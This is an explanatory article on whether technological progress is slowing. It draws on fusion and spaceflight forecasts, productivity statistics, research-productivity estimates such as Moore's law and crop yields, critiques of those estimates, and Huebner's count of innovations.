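# Is technological progress slowing? The evidence from fusion, spaceflight, longevity research and AI

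## What it means for technological progress to slow

Technological progress is improvement in what tools, machines and methods can do and in how cheaply they do it. Since about 2010, a number of economists, investors and writers have argued that this improvement has been slowing in rich countries for half a century, with computing as the main exception. Others hold that it is speeding up. The dispute matters for forecasts because people who expect thinking machines, greatly extended lives or minds copied onto computers usually assume that technology will keep advancing at least as fast as it has. Sceptics often respond by citing two technologies that disappointed, nuclear fusion power and human spaceflight.

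Expectations for fusion and spaceflight were high around 1970. A February 1968 magazine report on fusion, reprinted in part in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, was headed "Power within 30 years". The plasma physicist Richard Post (1971), in *Fusion*, thought that the first applications could come in the 1980s and that fusion's economic side should be in full swing by 1990. In the United States, the Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years, perhaps as early as 1981, and that a lunar base and an orbiting station for 50 to 100 people were also feasible. Both fields have fallen far short of these expectations. Only one machine has achieved net fusion energy, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post for a company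 that hopes to build the next. No power station runs on fusion, though some 70% of fusion firms still expect commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Banks (2026) in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*. Nobody has been to Mars, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, though NASA (2026) plans to return there in 2028.

### Four claims under one word

"Slowing" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the others.

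In its simplest form, the claim that technological progress is slowing means that some measure of performance is improving more slowly than it used to. *The End of the Future* (2011), by the investor Peter Thiel, uses travel speed, which rose for some four centuries with sailing ships, railways, cars and aircraft, until the supersonic Concorde left service in 2003 and the trend reversed. Jason Crawford's *If progress has stalled, we need to know why* adds American energy use per person, which grew for well over a century and went flat around 1970. Such measures are easy to check, but it is harder to show that they are the right ones, since flat energy use partly reflects more efficient machines. Crawford grants this but doubts that efficiency can explain all of the flattening.

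A different claim is that the same improvement now takes more research. Economists track this with research productivity, the percentage improvement in a technology per year divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a device by 10% a year, and thirty years later 4,000 researchers are still improving it by 10% a year. Research productivity has fallen by three quarters, although the device is improving as fast as before. If instead half the researchers leave and improvement drops from 10% to 5% a year, progress slows but research productivity stays the same. Spaceflight after Apollo partly fits this second pattern. The Space Task Group noted that by September 1969 NASA's annual spending had fallen from a peak of almost $6 billion to about $4 billion, and its workforce, including contractors, from 420,000 to about 190,000.

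Some writers mean instead that large breakthroughs have become rarer. Crawford compares the periods 1875 to 1925 and 1975 to 2025. In the first, people gained the telephone and radio; electric power; the internal combustion engine, with the car and the aeroplane; the first synthetic plastics and fertilisers; and public health measures based on the germ theory of disease. In the second, they gained the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. The contrast depends on counting by field, so computing counts as one breakthrough however much it changes. People have also had less time to find uses for recent inventions.

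The remaining claim is that inventions take longer to reach use. *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* (Scientific American, 2019), by the journalist Wade Roush, listed self-driving cars, flying cars, augmented-reality glasses, gene therapy and fusion as technologies stuck at the prototype stage. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so being on such a list doesn't show whether a technology has failed or is only late. A long wait also doesn't show that the science is slow, because cost, regulation or weak demand can hold up a product. Concorde reached the market and was the fastest airliner on it, but the middle class could never afford a ticket.

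### How the choice of scale can decide the answer

Even when two people agree on a single measure, they can look at the same numbers and disagree about whether progress has slowed. For example, one technology might start at 100 on an index and gain 5 points every year, while another starts at the same level and gains 5% every year.

| Year | Gains 5 points a year | Percentage gain over the next year | Gains 5% a year | Percentage gain over the next year |
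|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0% | 100 | 5% |
| 20 | 200 | 2.5% | 265 | 5% |
| 40 | 300 | 1.7% | 704 | 5% |
| 60 | 400 | 1.25% | 1,868 | 5% |

The technology that gains 5 points a year progresses steadily when measured in points but slows when measured in percentages. Its percentage growth rate falls by three quarters in 60 years, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last: 20 years, then 40, then 80.

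Inverting a measure, for example by tracking journey time instead of speed, has a similar effect. Raising a vehicle's speed from 100 to 200 kilometres an hour cuts five hours from a 1,000-kilometre journey, but raising it by the same amount again, to 300, cuts only one hour and forty minutes more.

Economists have this dispute about total factor productivity, the part of economic output that measured labour and capital do not explain, which they often use as a gauge of technology. Growth theory normally assumes that it grows exponentially. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that across countries and periods it instead rises by a roughly constant amount each year, with changes in the size of that amount in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Measured by these yearly increases, productivity growth has not slowed in the United States in recent decades, but it has slowed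 in the euro area since the late 1990s. Philippon's model predicts that the yearly gain in living standards will keep getting larger while the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. A summary from NYU Stern, Philippon's business school, concludes that falling percentages need not be disappointing as long as the yearly increases stay high.

Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon (2026) retested the American data more strictly in *Is Growth Additive?*. They initially gave the straight-line model a low probability, but after updating on the data they still preferred it to the exponential one. A comment in the online forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* relays critics' objection to the earlier paper, which is that exponentials fit better over longer periods and that the straight line's advantage in recent data comes mostly from how the model treats random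 error. The two sides may be closer than they sound, because a line that steepens three times in four centuries is hard to tell from an exponential over that long a period. For the past fifty years, though, the choice of model determines whether there is an American slowdown to explain.

### Diminishing returns and S-curves

Diminishing returns set in when each further unit of effort or money brings a smaller improvement than the one before. Most fusion machines, for example, hold very hot gas inside a magnetic field, and the longer they hold it the better. Post explained that in a ring-shaped machine, the holding time grows with the square of the machine's dimensions. Volume grows with the cube, so doubling every dimension gives four times the holding time for eight times the volume, and doubling again gives sixteen times for sixty-four. If cost follows volume, each extra dollar adds less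 holding time than the last, even though the physics works as intended and the machine keeps getting better.

Many technologies seem to follow an S-curve, a path of improvement that starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens towards a limit. The usual mathematical form is the logistic curve. Write *y* for performance, *L* for the limit and *k* for a constant; the rate of improvement is then

*k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*).

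The *y* in the middle means that improvement builds on what already exists. The bracket is the fraction of the limit still to be reached, and it shrinks to zero as *y* nears *L*. If *k* is 20% a year, a technology improves by 18% a year at one tenth of its limit, 10% at half and 2% at nine tenths. The absolute gains at those points are 1.8%, 5% and 1.8% of the limit per year. So on the same S-curve, percentage growth slows from the start, while absolute gains increase until halfway. Early on, the bracket is so close to 1 that the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, which makes it very hard to estimate the limit from the data.

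The limit applies to a particular technology. Propeller aircraft lose efficiency as the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound, and jet engines avoided the problem by doing without a propeller. Thiel's history of travel is a series of such replacements, in which each new kind of vehicle started its own S-curve as the old one levelled off. Fusion research had gone through a similar replacement by 1971. For years, ring-shaped machines seemed to follow a rule that the physicist David Bohm had proposed, under which magnetic fields hold plasma less well as it gets hotter. The rule held in the largest such machine of the mid-1960s, at Princeton, and seemed to be a fundamental barrier. Then a Soviet design, the tokamak, held its plasma far longer than Bohm's rule allowed, and Princeton confirmed the result.

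A flattening curve is thus good evidence that one approach is slowing, but weak evidence that the whole field is. However, a successor is not guaranteed. Airlines still have no faster replacement for Concorde more than twenty years after its last flight.

### Stagnation and acceleration

Three writers often cited for the view that progress has stagnated disagree about the cause and how long the stagnation will last. Thiel contrasts quick progress in the "world of bits" (computers and the internet) with slow progress in the world of atoms (transport, energy and medicine). He mostly blames a culture that has become afraid of risk. Around the time he published *The Great Stagnation* (2011), the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that the stagnation would end within twenty years. Robert Gordon, an economic historian, is the most pessimistic of the three. He thinks no foreseeable technology can change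 daily life as much as the advances of the century before 1970 did.

The cause of a slowdown matters because it affects whether progress can speed up again. *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, includes Thiel among those who blame avoidable choices, such as putting safety and regulation ahead of ambitious projects. If they are right, a society could speed up again by choosing differently, and a stalled technology tells us little about physical limits. If the problems themselves have become harder, reform will help much less.

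The inventor Ray Kurzweil takes the opposite view. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each generation of tools helps to build the next, so that capability grows exponentially and a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit. Kurzweil and the stagnationists can agree about any single S-curve, but they disagree about whether the next one will come and how soon.

### The argument from fusion and spaceflight

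The case for discounting bold forecasts rests on three premises:

1. Fusion and human spaceflight advanced quickly in the mid-twentieth century and then stalled.
2. They are representative of hard technologies in general.
3. AI, life extension and mind uploading (copying a person's mind to a computer by scanning the brain and running a simulation of it) are alike enough to fusion and spaceflight to share their fate.

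The argument needs all three premises to be true. Someone who gave each an independent 70% chance would give all three together only about 34%. The conclusion could still be right for other reasons, since a forecast of machine intelligence may be wrong whether or not anyone built Moon bases.

Testing premise 1 requires performance records, such as how much energy fusion experiments have returned for the energy put in, what it costs to lift a kilogram into orbit, and how far crews have travelled. Missed forecasts are a poor substitute, because a technology can improve steadily and still disappoint people who expected too much. The records also need to be compared with spending. A stall that follows a budget cut is weak evidence of diminishing returns, much weaker than one that persists through decades of generous funding. Post warned that his timetable could not be met with "a static or declining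 budget". *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* describes a 1976 government plan for fusion electricity by 2000, which assumed that a series of test facilities would be ready on time. The Space Task Group costed several programmes and rejected the fastest as unaffordable; its cheapest included no human spaceflight after the remaining Apollo missions.

Premise 2 is at risk of selection bias. Fusion and Moon bases come to mind because they disappointed, and a list of disappointments will always suggest decline. In his column, Roush infers a general slowdown from home robots, a failed Moon-rover contest and the stuck prototypes, though he allows that computing power is an exception. A fairer test would choose a reference class, the set of past cases taken as comparable, without looking at how those cases turned out. Productivity statistics come closest to covering everything,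 but they combine the effects of technology with those of whatever else changes output. Counts of inventions, patents and scientific papers are also broad, but they give every item the same weight regardless of its importance.

Premise 3 depends on how alike the fields are, and the stagnation camp's own distinction between "bits" and "atoms" weakens it. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) lists software, data and networks under Thiel's "bits", and energy, transportation, manufacturing and medicine under "atoms". AI is mostly bits, although producing the chips and electricity it runs on involves atoms. Life extension is medicine. Mind uploading needs both, a physical scan of a brain and then a computation. A slowdown confined to atoms would therefore be evidence against life extension and the scanning half of uploading, but hardly against AI. Direct measurements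 of progress in each field are better evidence on this premise than any analogy, and the track record of past forecasts shows how far to trust new forecasters. Theory is also useful, chiefly on bottlenecks, the steps that limit the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. For example, even if an AI designs a drug in an afternoon, it still takes years to learn whether the people who take it live longer.

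## Productivity statistics and the research effort behind them

The broadest evidence on a slowdown comes from total factor productivity (TFP), but what TFP can show about technology depends on how economists compute it.

### How economists compute total factor productivity

The method comes from the economist Robert Solow, whose work of the 1950s Crawford's *Draft for comment* retraces. Solow wrote the output of an economy as

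*Y* = *A* × *K*ᵅ × *L*¹⁻ᵅ

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, software), *L* is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. *A* is TFP. Nobody can observe *A* directly, so economists infer it from the rest. In growth rates, the equation becomes

growth of *A* = growth of *Y* − α × growth of *K* − (1 − α) × growth of *L*.

Solow found that *A* almost doubled in the United States between 1909 and 1949. Output per worker more than doubled over those years, while capital per worker rose only about 30%. He attributed 87.5% of the gain in output per worker to *A* and the rest to capital, which surprised economists, who had concentrated on capital.

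The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) applies the same idea in finer detail. The Bureau weights hours of work by the pay of workers grouped by age, education and sex, and about 90 kinds of asset by their estimated rental prices. In 2025, the output of American private business outside farming grew by 2.6%. Capital grew by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%, which the Bureau combined into input growth of 1.7%, so capital had a weight of just under 40%. TFP growth was the remaining 0.8%, calculated from unrounded figures.

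TFP is a remainder, so it includes anything that raises output without adding measured labour or capital. The Bureau lists efficiency improvements, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses alongside technological change. TFP can also fall without any loss of knowledge. A reader commenting on Crawford's draft gave the example of Venezuela, whose productivity dropped as its institutions decayed.

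Total factor productivity (TFP) misses some technological progress. The Bureau counts research and development (R&D) and software as capital, so it subtracts part of research's contribution to output when calculating TFP. Its main series also excludes government and non-profit institutions. A treatment that gives people ten more years of life does not raise TFP unless business output also rises. An invention counts only once firms use it, which may be decades after it is made.

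### American growth since 1920

Crawford uses Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* for the long comparison. The Bureau's figures and a separate series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco cover recent decades. The San Francisco series adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) summarised it up to the middle of 2026.

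| Period | Output per hour, % a year | TFP, % a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 2.82 | 1.89 | Gordon, in Crawford |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62 | about 0.5, except in 1994–2004 | Gordon, in Crawford |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
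| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2 | Li |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Li |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 | Li |

The sources' methods differ too much for close comparison, but all show the same broad pattern. Productivity growth was fast until about 1970 and slow afterwards, with a revival from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and a smaller one since the pandemic. If output per hour had kept growing at its pre-1970 rate, it would have been about two thirds higher by 2014 than it was. The 1990s revival is hard to reconcile with the view that technological progress has been slowing steadily, since a steady slowdown would not reverse for a decade.

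Productivity growth in a single year is weak evidence about technological progress. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page in the Federal Reserve's online database, gives total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The fall in 2022 came from swings in output and employment during the pandemic and recovery, not from worse American technology. First estimates are also revised. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025), new source data added 0.2 percentage points to 2024 TFP growth in private business, nine months after the original release.

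The latest productivity figures conflict. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment or use it more heavily. Li calculates that investment and heavier use of workers and machines have contributed 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5% annual growth since early 2023, nearly double their earlier contribution. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page shows that TFP rose 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but fell 0.42% when adjusted for how heavily workers and machines were used.

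It is therefore unclear whether AI's effects have begun to show in these numbers. Li finds that the industries adopting AI fastest are not, as a group, contributing more to productivity growth than they did before the pandemic. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth. The model put the chance that the country had entered a high-growth period at 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on TFP. It was also uncertain when the researchers reran it with data ending in 1997, although a boom was already under way, and output per hour gave the higher probability then too. The comparison shows that a boom can be under way before the model clearly detects it, but a false start might look much the same at this stage.

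### How much of the slowdown is technology

Gordon thinks the long record shows the end of an exceptional century. Crawford quotes him as saying that advances since 1970 have mostly served entertainment, communication and the handling of information, while food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions have improved more slowly than before. Gordon adds that education levels and women's employment are no longer rising as they once did. Those two trends affect living standards, but they belong on the labour side of Solow's equation, so both could stall without any slowdown in invention.

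Cowen wrote in *The Great Stagnation* that, apart from the internet, material life was not so different from that of 1953, when people already had cars, refrigerators and electric light. Crawford was sceptical of the stagnation thesis at first but changed his mind after going through the evidence. He takes a milder view than Gordon, arguing that American progress has slowed from its peak in the late nineteenth to mid-twentieth century but is still fast by pre-industrial standards.

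In RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress* (2025), finance professor Edward Podolski calls growth in output per hour the most important long-run indicator of technological progress, and points to its fall in the United States from 2.1% a year in 1990–2005 to 1.4% in 2005–2025. But growth in the Bureau's series sped up again after 2019, which the 2005–2025 average doesn't show. Output per hour is also a worse gauge of technology than TFP, because it includes the effect of extra equipment.

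Productivity statistics miss some of the benefits of digital goods. People pay nothing for a Wikipedia article or a Google search, so when they drop a paid encyclopaedia for a free one, measured output shrinks although they are better off. Crawford gives two reasons to doubt that this explains the slowdown. First, the economist Chad Syverson found that estimates of the internet's unpaid benefits were at most a tenth of the trillions of dollars of output lost to slower growth. Second, Gordon argues that output figures have always missed such benefits, including free radio and television, the value of lives saved by cheap penicillin, and streets that cars had cleared of horse manure. Mismeasurement could produce a slowdown only if the missing part had grown a great deal.

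José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, accepts that the economy slowed but denies that technology in general slowed with it. In 2016 he reviewed performance curves for various technologies and found no general slowdown. Nintil's *The Great Stagnation* adds that batteries and solar panels have kept improving since then, and that single-cell sequencing, a new category of technology, did not exist until 2009. The curves also don't bend around 1970, the year usually highlighted in charts of stagnation. Ricón suggests that research might be going well but that something, perhaps institutions or an oil shock, has disrupted the link between the laboratory and the economy.

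He prefers to ask why each technology is late. Flying cars, for example, had prototypes in 1949. One that takes off like an aeroplane needs a runway, and one that takes off vertically needs far more power. Burning fuel for that power blows hot exhaust at people on the ground, and batteries were too heavy for a long time. Noise and regulation are further obstacles. These problems have little to do with why cancer is hard to cure.

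Ricón's case has two gaps. As he admits, his curves cover only existing technologies whose progress can be plotted as a number, so wholly new ones could have become rarer without his noticing. The curves also don't show how many people it takes to keep progress steady.

### Counting the researchers behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues address that last problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020; earlier working paper 2017). To measure research productivity, they count "effective researchers" by dividing all R&D spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. If a laboratory spends $10 million when such a graduate earns $50,000, it has 200 effective researchers. If it later spends $40 million when a graduate earns $100,000, it has 400, although its budget has quadrupled.

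Dividing research spending by pay prevents the same staff from seeming to grow whenever wages rise. It also puts equipment and people on one scale, and gives less weight to weaker researchers as long as their employers pay them less.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A two-year doubling is a continuously compounded growth rate of 35% a year (the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693, divided by 2). Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. For the research behind it, they added up spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, including firms that are no longer famous, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Over the 43 years, the effective number of researchers grew by a factor of 18. The annual rate is

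ln 18 ÷ 43 = 2.89 ÷ 43 ≈ 6.7% a year,

which is within rounding of the 6.8% that Bloom and colleagues report. Since chips were improving no faster at the end than at the start, research productivity fell at that same rate and halved about every ten years.

The figure of 18 depends on which research the team counts. Firms like Intel came to do much research unrelated to transistor density, so the team also counted each firm's spending in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents. Productivity then falls by a factor of 8, or 4.8% a year, which is still a large decline. A broader count gives a factor of 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. The same effect could bias the main result if the team missed other early spending.

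### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers working on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while research productivity fell 52-fold. The fall is 12-fold if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, because that research grew more slowly. Cotton is an exception on this wider count, with research productivity rising by 1.3% a year.

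For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the years of life saved by falling death rates. It multiplies the share of deaths that a disease causes by the years lost to each such death, and then by the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. Good figures for spending by disease were not available, so the paper uses the number of scientific publications, or of published clinical trials, to represent research effort. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one. Research productivity in cancer had risen in the decade before that, which suggests that progress in some fields gets easier before it gets harder.

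The size of the decline in research productivity depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell nearly fivefold when effort is measured by the number of trials, but only 1.2-fold when it is measured by the number of publications. New drug approvals also did not keep pace with research effort.

In the cases above, research effort rose within single products. This counts against the explanation that total research grew because the economy kept adding products, each with a fixed team that remained as productive as before. Case studies might also mislead because research on old products could become less productive while the invention of new ones goes as well as ever. To test this, Bloom and colleagues examined the whole economy, using TFP growth as the output of research and national investment in intellectual property as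 the input. That investment is mostly R&D but also includes software, music, books and films.

By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The increase in researchers, which brought no extra growth, accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. Research productivity has fallen by an average of 5.3% a year, which halves it every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

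They also examined publicly traded American companies, using growth in sales, employment or market value as a rough sign of new ideas. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because a company can gain sales without inventing anything, and the main sample left out any decade in which a firm shrank. Including the shrinking firms gave similar results.

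### The idea production function

A short equation makes "getting harder" precise. If *A* is the level of a technology and *S* the effective number of researchers, then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*⁻ᵝ × *S*.

Here *c* is a constant, and *c* × *A*⁻ᵝ is research productivity. The exponent β (beta) sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed percentage growth rate for ever. If it is positive, every advance makes the next percentage gain more expensive. For growth to stay steady, research effort must grow too, and the two rates are linked:

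growth rate of *A* = growth rate of *S* ÷ β.

Bloom and colleagues estimated β wherever they had measured output as a percentage growth rate, which excludes the medical cases.

| Case | Years | Research productivity, % a year | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2 | 11 | 4.5 |
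| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3 | rising | −0.9 |
| Heart disease, per publication | 1968–2011 | −3.7 | 19 | – |
| All cancers, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6 | 116 | – |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | 13 | 3.4 |

Chips have an unusually low β, although their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. Each doubling of transistor numbers made the next percentage gain only about 15% harder (2 to the power 0.2 is 1.15), but over more than twenty doublings that compounds to roughly the factor of 18. In the economy as a whole, one doubling of TFP makes further growth about ten times harder. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the technology advanced so far, as demand for better chips made ever more research worth paying for.

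This changes what a falling research productivity means for a forecast. One of the fastest-improving technologies of the past half-century shows one of the clearest declines, so a decline on its own is a poor sign that a field is about to stall. It does show that continued progress depends on continued growth in effort. With research effort frozen at its starting level, the equation gives a growth rate after *t* years of

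*g* ÷ (1 + β × *g* × *t*),

where *g* is the starting rate. For chips, that means a fall from 35% a year in 1971 to about 9% in 2014, slower but still rapid. In the economy as a whole, starting from TFP growth of 1.5% a year, the rate would halve in about 20 years.

### Percentages and the meaning of an idea

Much of the criticism concerns what counts as one unit of progress. In a brief note, *Should-Read* (2017), the Berkeley economist DeLong agreed that innovation is getting harder by the measure Bloom and colleagues use, but asked why a constant percentage gain should be the benchmark.

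Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show that estimates of research productivity can depend heavily on whether each idea is assumed to add a fixed percentage or a fixed number of transistors to a chip. Under the first assumption, productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. But chips were gaining about 1.2 million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the researchers, so under the second assumption productivity rose about 64,000-fold. The transistor curve alone is not enough to determine which assumption is right.

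Guzey and colleagues also object that the paper is inconsistent. It measures progress in chips and crops by percentages but progress against disease by years of life, on the grounds that life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. They point out that crop yields rose in a straight line too. If researchers choose the scale on which a trend looks steady, output is constant by design, and research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers grows, whatever the pace of progress. For medicine, Guzey and colleagues tried a scale on which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, since the risk of dying rises steeply with age. On that scale, research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

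Bloom and colleagues concede part of this. They call their unit a convenient definition and write that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But measuring absolute gains reverses the result only for chips, because exponential growth has multiplied their performance so much more than in the other cases. If corn yields gain the same number of bushels each year while effective researchers multiply by 5 (or by 23, on the narrow count), each researcher still contributes far fewer bushels. For the economy as a whole, TFP growing at 1.5% a year roughly triples in seventy years, so a percentage point of growth at the end is three times as large in absolute terms as at the start. That shrinks the 41-fold fall in research productivity to about 14-fold, which is still severe.

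Crawford uses an analogy to show how odd the definition looks. A company has five salespeople who each close $1 million of business a year, and its sales are doubling annually. A year later it has ten salespeople, and sales are still doubling. If "sales productivity" is the growth rate divided by the size of the team, it has halved, even though each salesperson still closes $1 million a year.

He also explains where the definition comes from. In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, an assumption he made partly for mathematical convenience. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that growth had not sped up even though the number of American scientists and engineers in R&D had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Crawford quotes, noted that if growth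 had kept pace with the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year. Percentage growth is therefore the right measure for testing Romer's assumption, which fails badly, but it is less obviously the right measure of whether inventors are running out of inventions.

Guzey and colleagues raise a further objection that is harder to answer. They argue that studies of single technologies cannot settle the general question, because anyone studying computing a century ago would have looked at gears, relays or vacuum tubes and could not have foreseen the transistor. Bloom made much the same point in an interview with Cowen, saying that individual fields obviously slow down and that what matters is whether enough new ones appear. The general claim therefore depends on economy-wide figures. These are based on TFP, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation.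 Their complaint is reasonable, since the remainder includes much besides innovation. Still, research effort has risen 23-fold without faster growth, and bad institutions or a slow spread of inventions would have to explain that very large gap.

### Why harder ideas need not mean stagnation

Even if research productivity is falling, as Bloom and colleagues find, growth need not stagnate. In their account, growth equals research productivity multiplied by research effort, and for most of the twentieth century effort rose fast enough to offset the fall in productivity. Crawford adds that researchers also gain better tools, from spreadsheets to space telescopes, so they get better at finding ideas even as ideas get harder to find.

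Crawford's strongest argument is that growth sped up over the past thousand years. If the exhaustion of easy ideas were the only force at work, progress would have been fastest in prehistory, when every easy idea was still available, and would have slowed ever since. Ideas were presumably getting harder to find long before 1970, so the slowdown after that date has to be explained by something that changed around then. Crawford suspects institutions, which have changed enormously since the middle of the century and which the models leave out. He also notes that research productivity is a remainder, so anything that delays an invention between the laboratory and general use will lower it.

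This weakens the argument that progress will stall because ideas are getting harder to find, but research effort still has to keep growing exponentially, which may become difficult. A country can manage that for a while by moving more of its workers into research. That share cannot rise for ever, so in Jones's model long-run growth depends on population growth, and world population growth has been slowing for over fifty years. Crawford accepts this as a long-term concern but doesn't think it explains the slowdown so far, because research spending and the number of researchers have kept rising. If machines could do the research, research effort could keep growing without more people.

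### Falling average ability as a rival explanation

In a newer paper, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attribute part of the decline to a fall in researchers' average ability. They observe that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers would be less able on average, and output per researcher would fall even if ideas had not become harder to find. They estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017.

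Nobody tested researchers' ability over those years, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. They found that people who leave research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than the researchers who stay, and that people who move into research had been earning more than the colleagues they leave. These patterns suggest that research attracts able people and that those close to choosing other work are less able than the average researcher. Pay among researchers and graduates has also become more unequal since 1960, as one would expect if universities had been admitting less able students. Most of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability comes from this expansion of higher education. The share of graduates who become researchers has shrunk, which raised the average slightly.

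The estimate depends on a model. Ekerdt and Wu had detailed earnings surveys only from 1992 onwards, so they used the shape of the pay distribution to extend the result back to 1960, assuming that ability follows a particular bell-shaped curve. They cite some independent support from a study of Denmark, where an expansion of doctoral places in 2002 coincided with a substantial drop in the average IQ of those who enrolled.

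Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average pay of graduates to adjust for differences in researchers' ability, since weaker researchers earn less. But if the average graduate has become less able, that figure understates what a researcher of constant quality now costs, so the count of effective researchers is too high. They acknowledge this weakness and report similar results when they divide by national income per person instead.

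In any case, a halving of ability could not explain the whole decline. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity across the economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. If the full 49% were applied on top of their own correction for pay, a fourfold fall would remain.

More importantly, the dilution of talent ends once the share of people in research stops rising, whereas ideas that have become harder to find stay that way. Earlier estimates treated the whole decline as permanent, which Ekerdt and Wu argue made β too large. Removing the temporary part raises the long-run growth rate that such models predict by a factor of 1.85. In Jones's model, that adds half a percentage point to annual income growth, so that after 138 years income per person would be twice what the older prediction implied.

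## Counts of inventions, patents and citations

A direct count of inventions avoids the delay before they show up in productivity statistics, but someone has to decide what qualifies as an invention and what to divide the total by.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, made such a count independently of his employer. His paper *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 and that the world had already reached about 85% of the technology it could ever develop economically. Several futurists disputed this the same year, and their objections also apply to later counts.

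### Huebner's curve

Huebner used a 2004 reference book by Bunch and Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology. He took the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided each year's number by the world's population. This rate rose until the nineteenth century, with dips in wartime, and fell throughout the twentieth.

He then compared two models. If technology has no limit, every invention gives people more to build on, and innovations per person should grow exponentially. If it has one, innovations per person should follow a bell curve that peaks halfway to the limit and then sinks towards zero. The running total then traces an S-curve. Huebner had an economic limit in mind. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, for example, but it would never be worth the cost. The bell curve fitted better. Adjusted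 for a growing population, it was

*r* = 15.11 × *P*ᵏ × exp(−0.00001732 × [*P*ᵏ × (*t* − 1832)]²), with *k* = 0.3078,

where *r* is innovations a year per billion people, *P* is world population in billions and *t* is the year. The formula gives about 16 for 1873 and between 5 and 6 for 2004. To get from this rate to a level of technology, Huebner multiplied it by population and added up the results over all years, past and future. By 2004, 85% of the total lay in the past. The same sum gave 90% for 2018 and 95% for 2038.

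Those percentages depend heavily on the choice of curve. The area under a bell curve is finite, so fitting one always produces a limit, and the data only determine where it lies. The one alternative Huebner tested, exponential growth in innovations per person, was easy to reject. He did not test a steady pace of invention combined with a growing population, which would make the rate per person fall even if technology had no limit.

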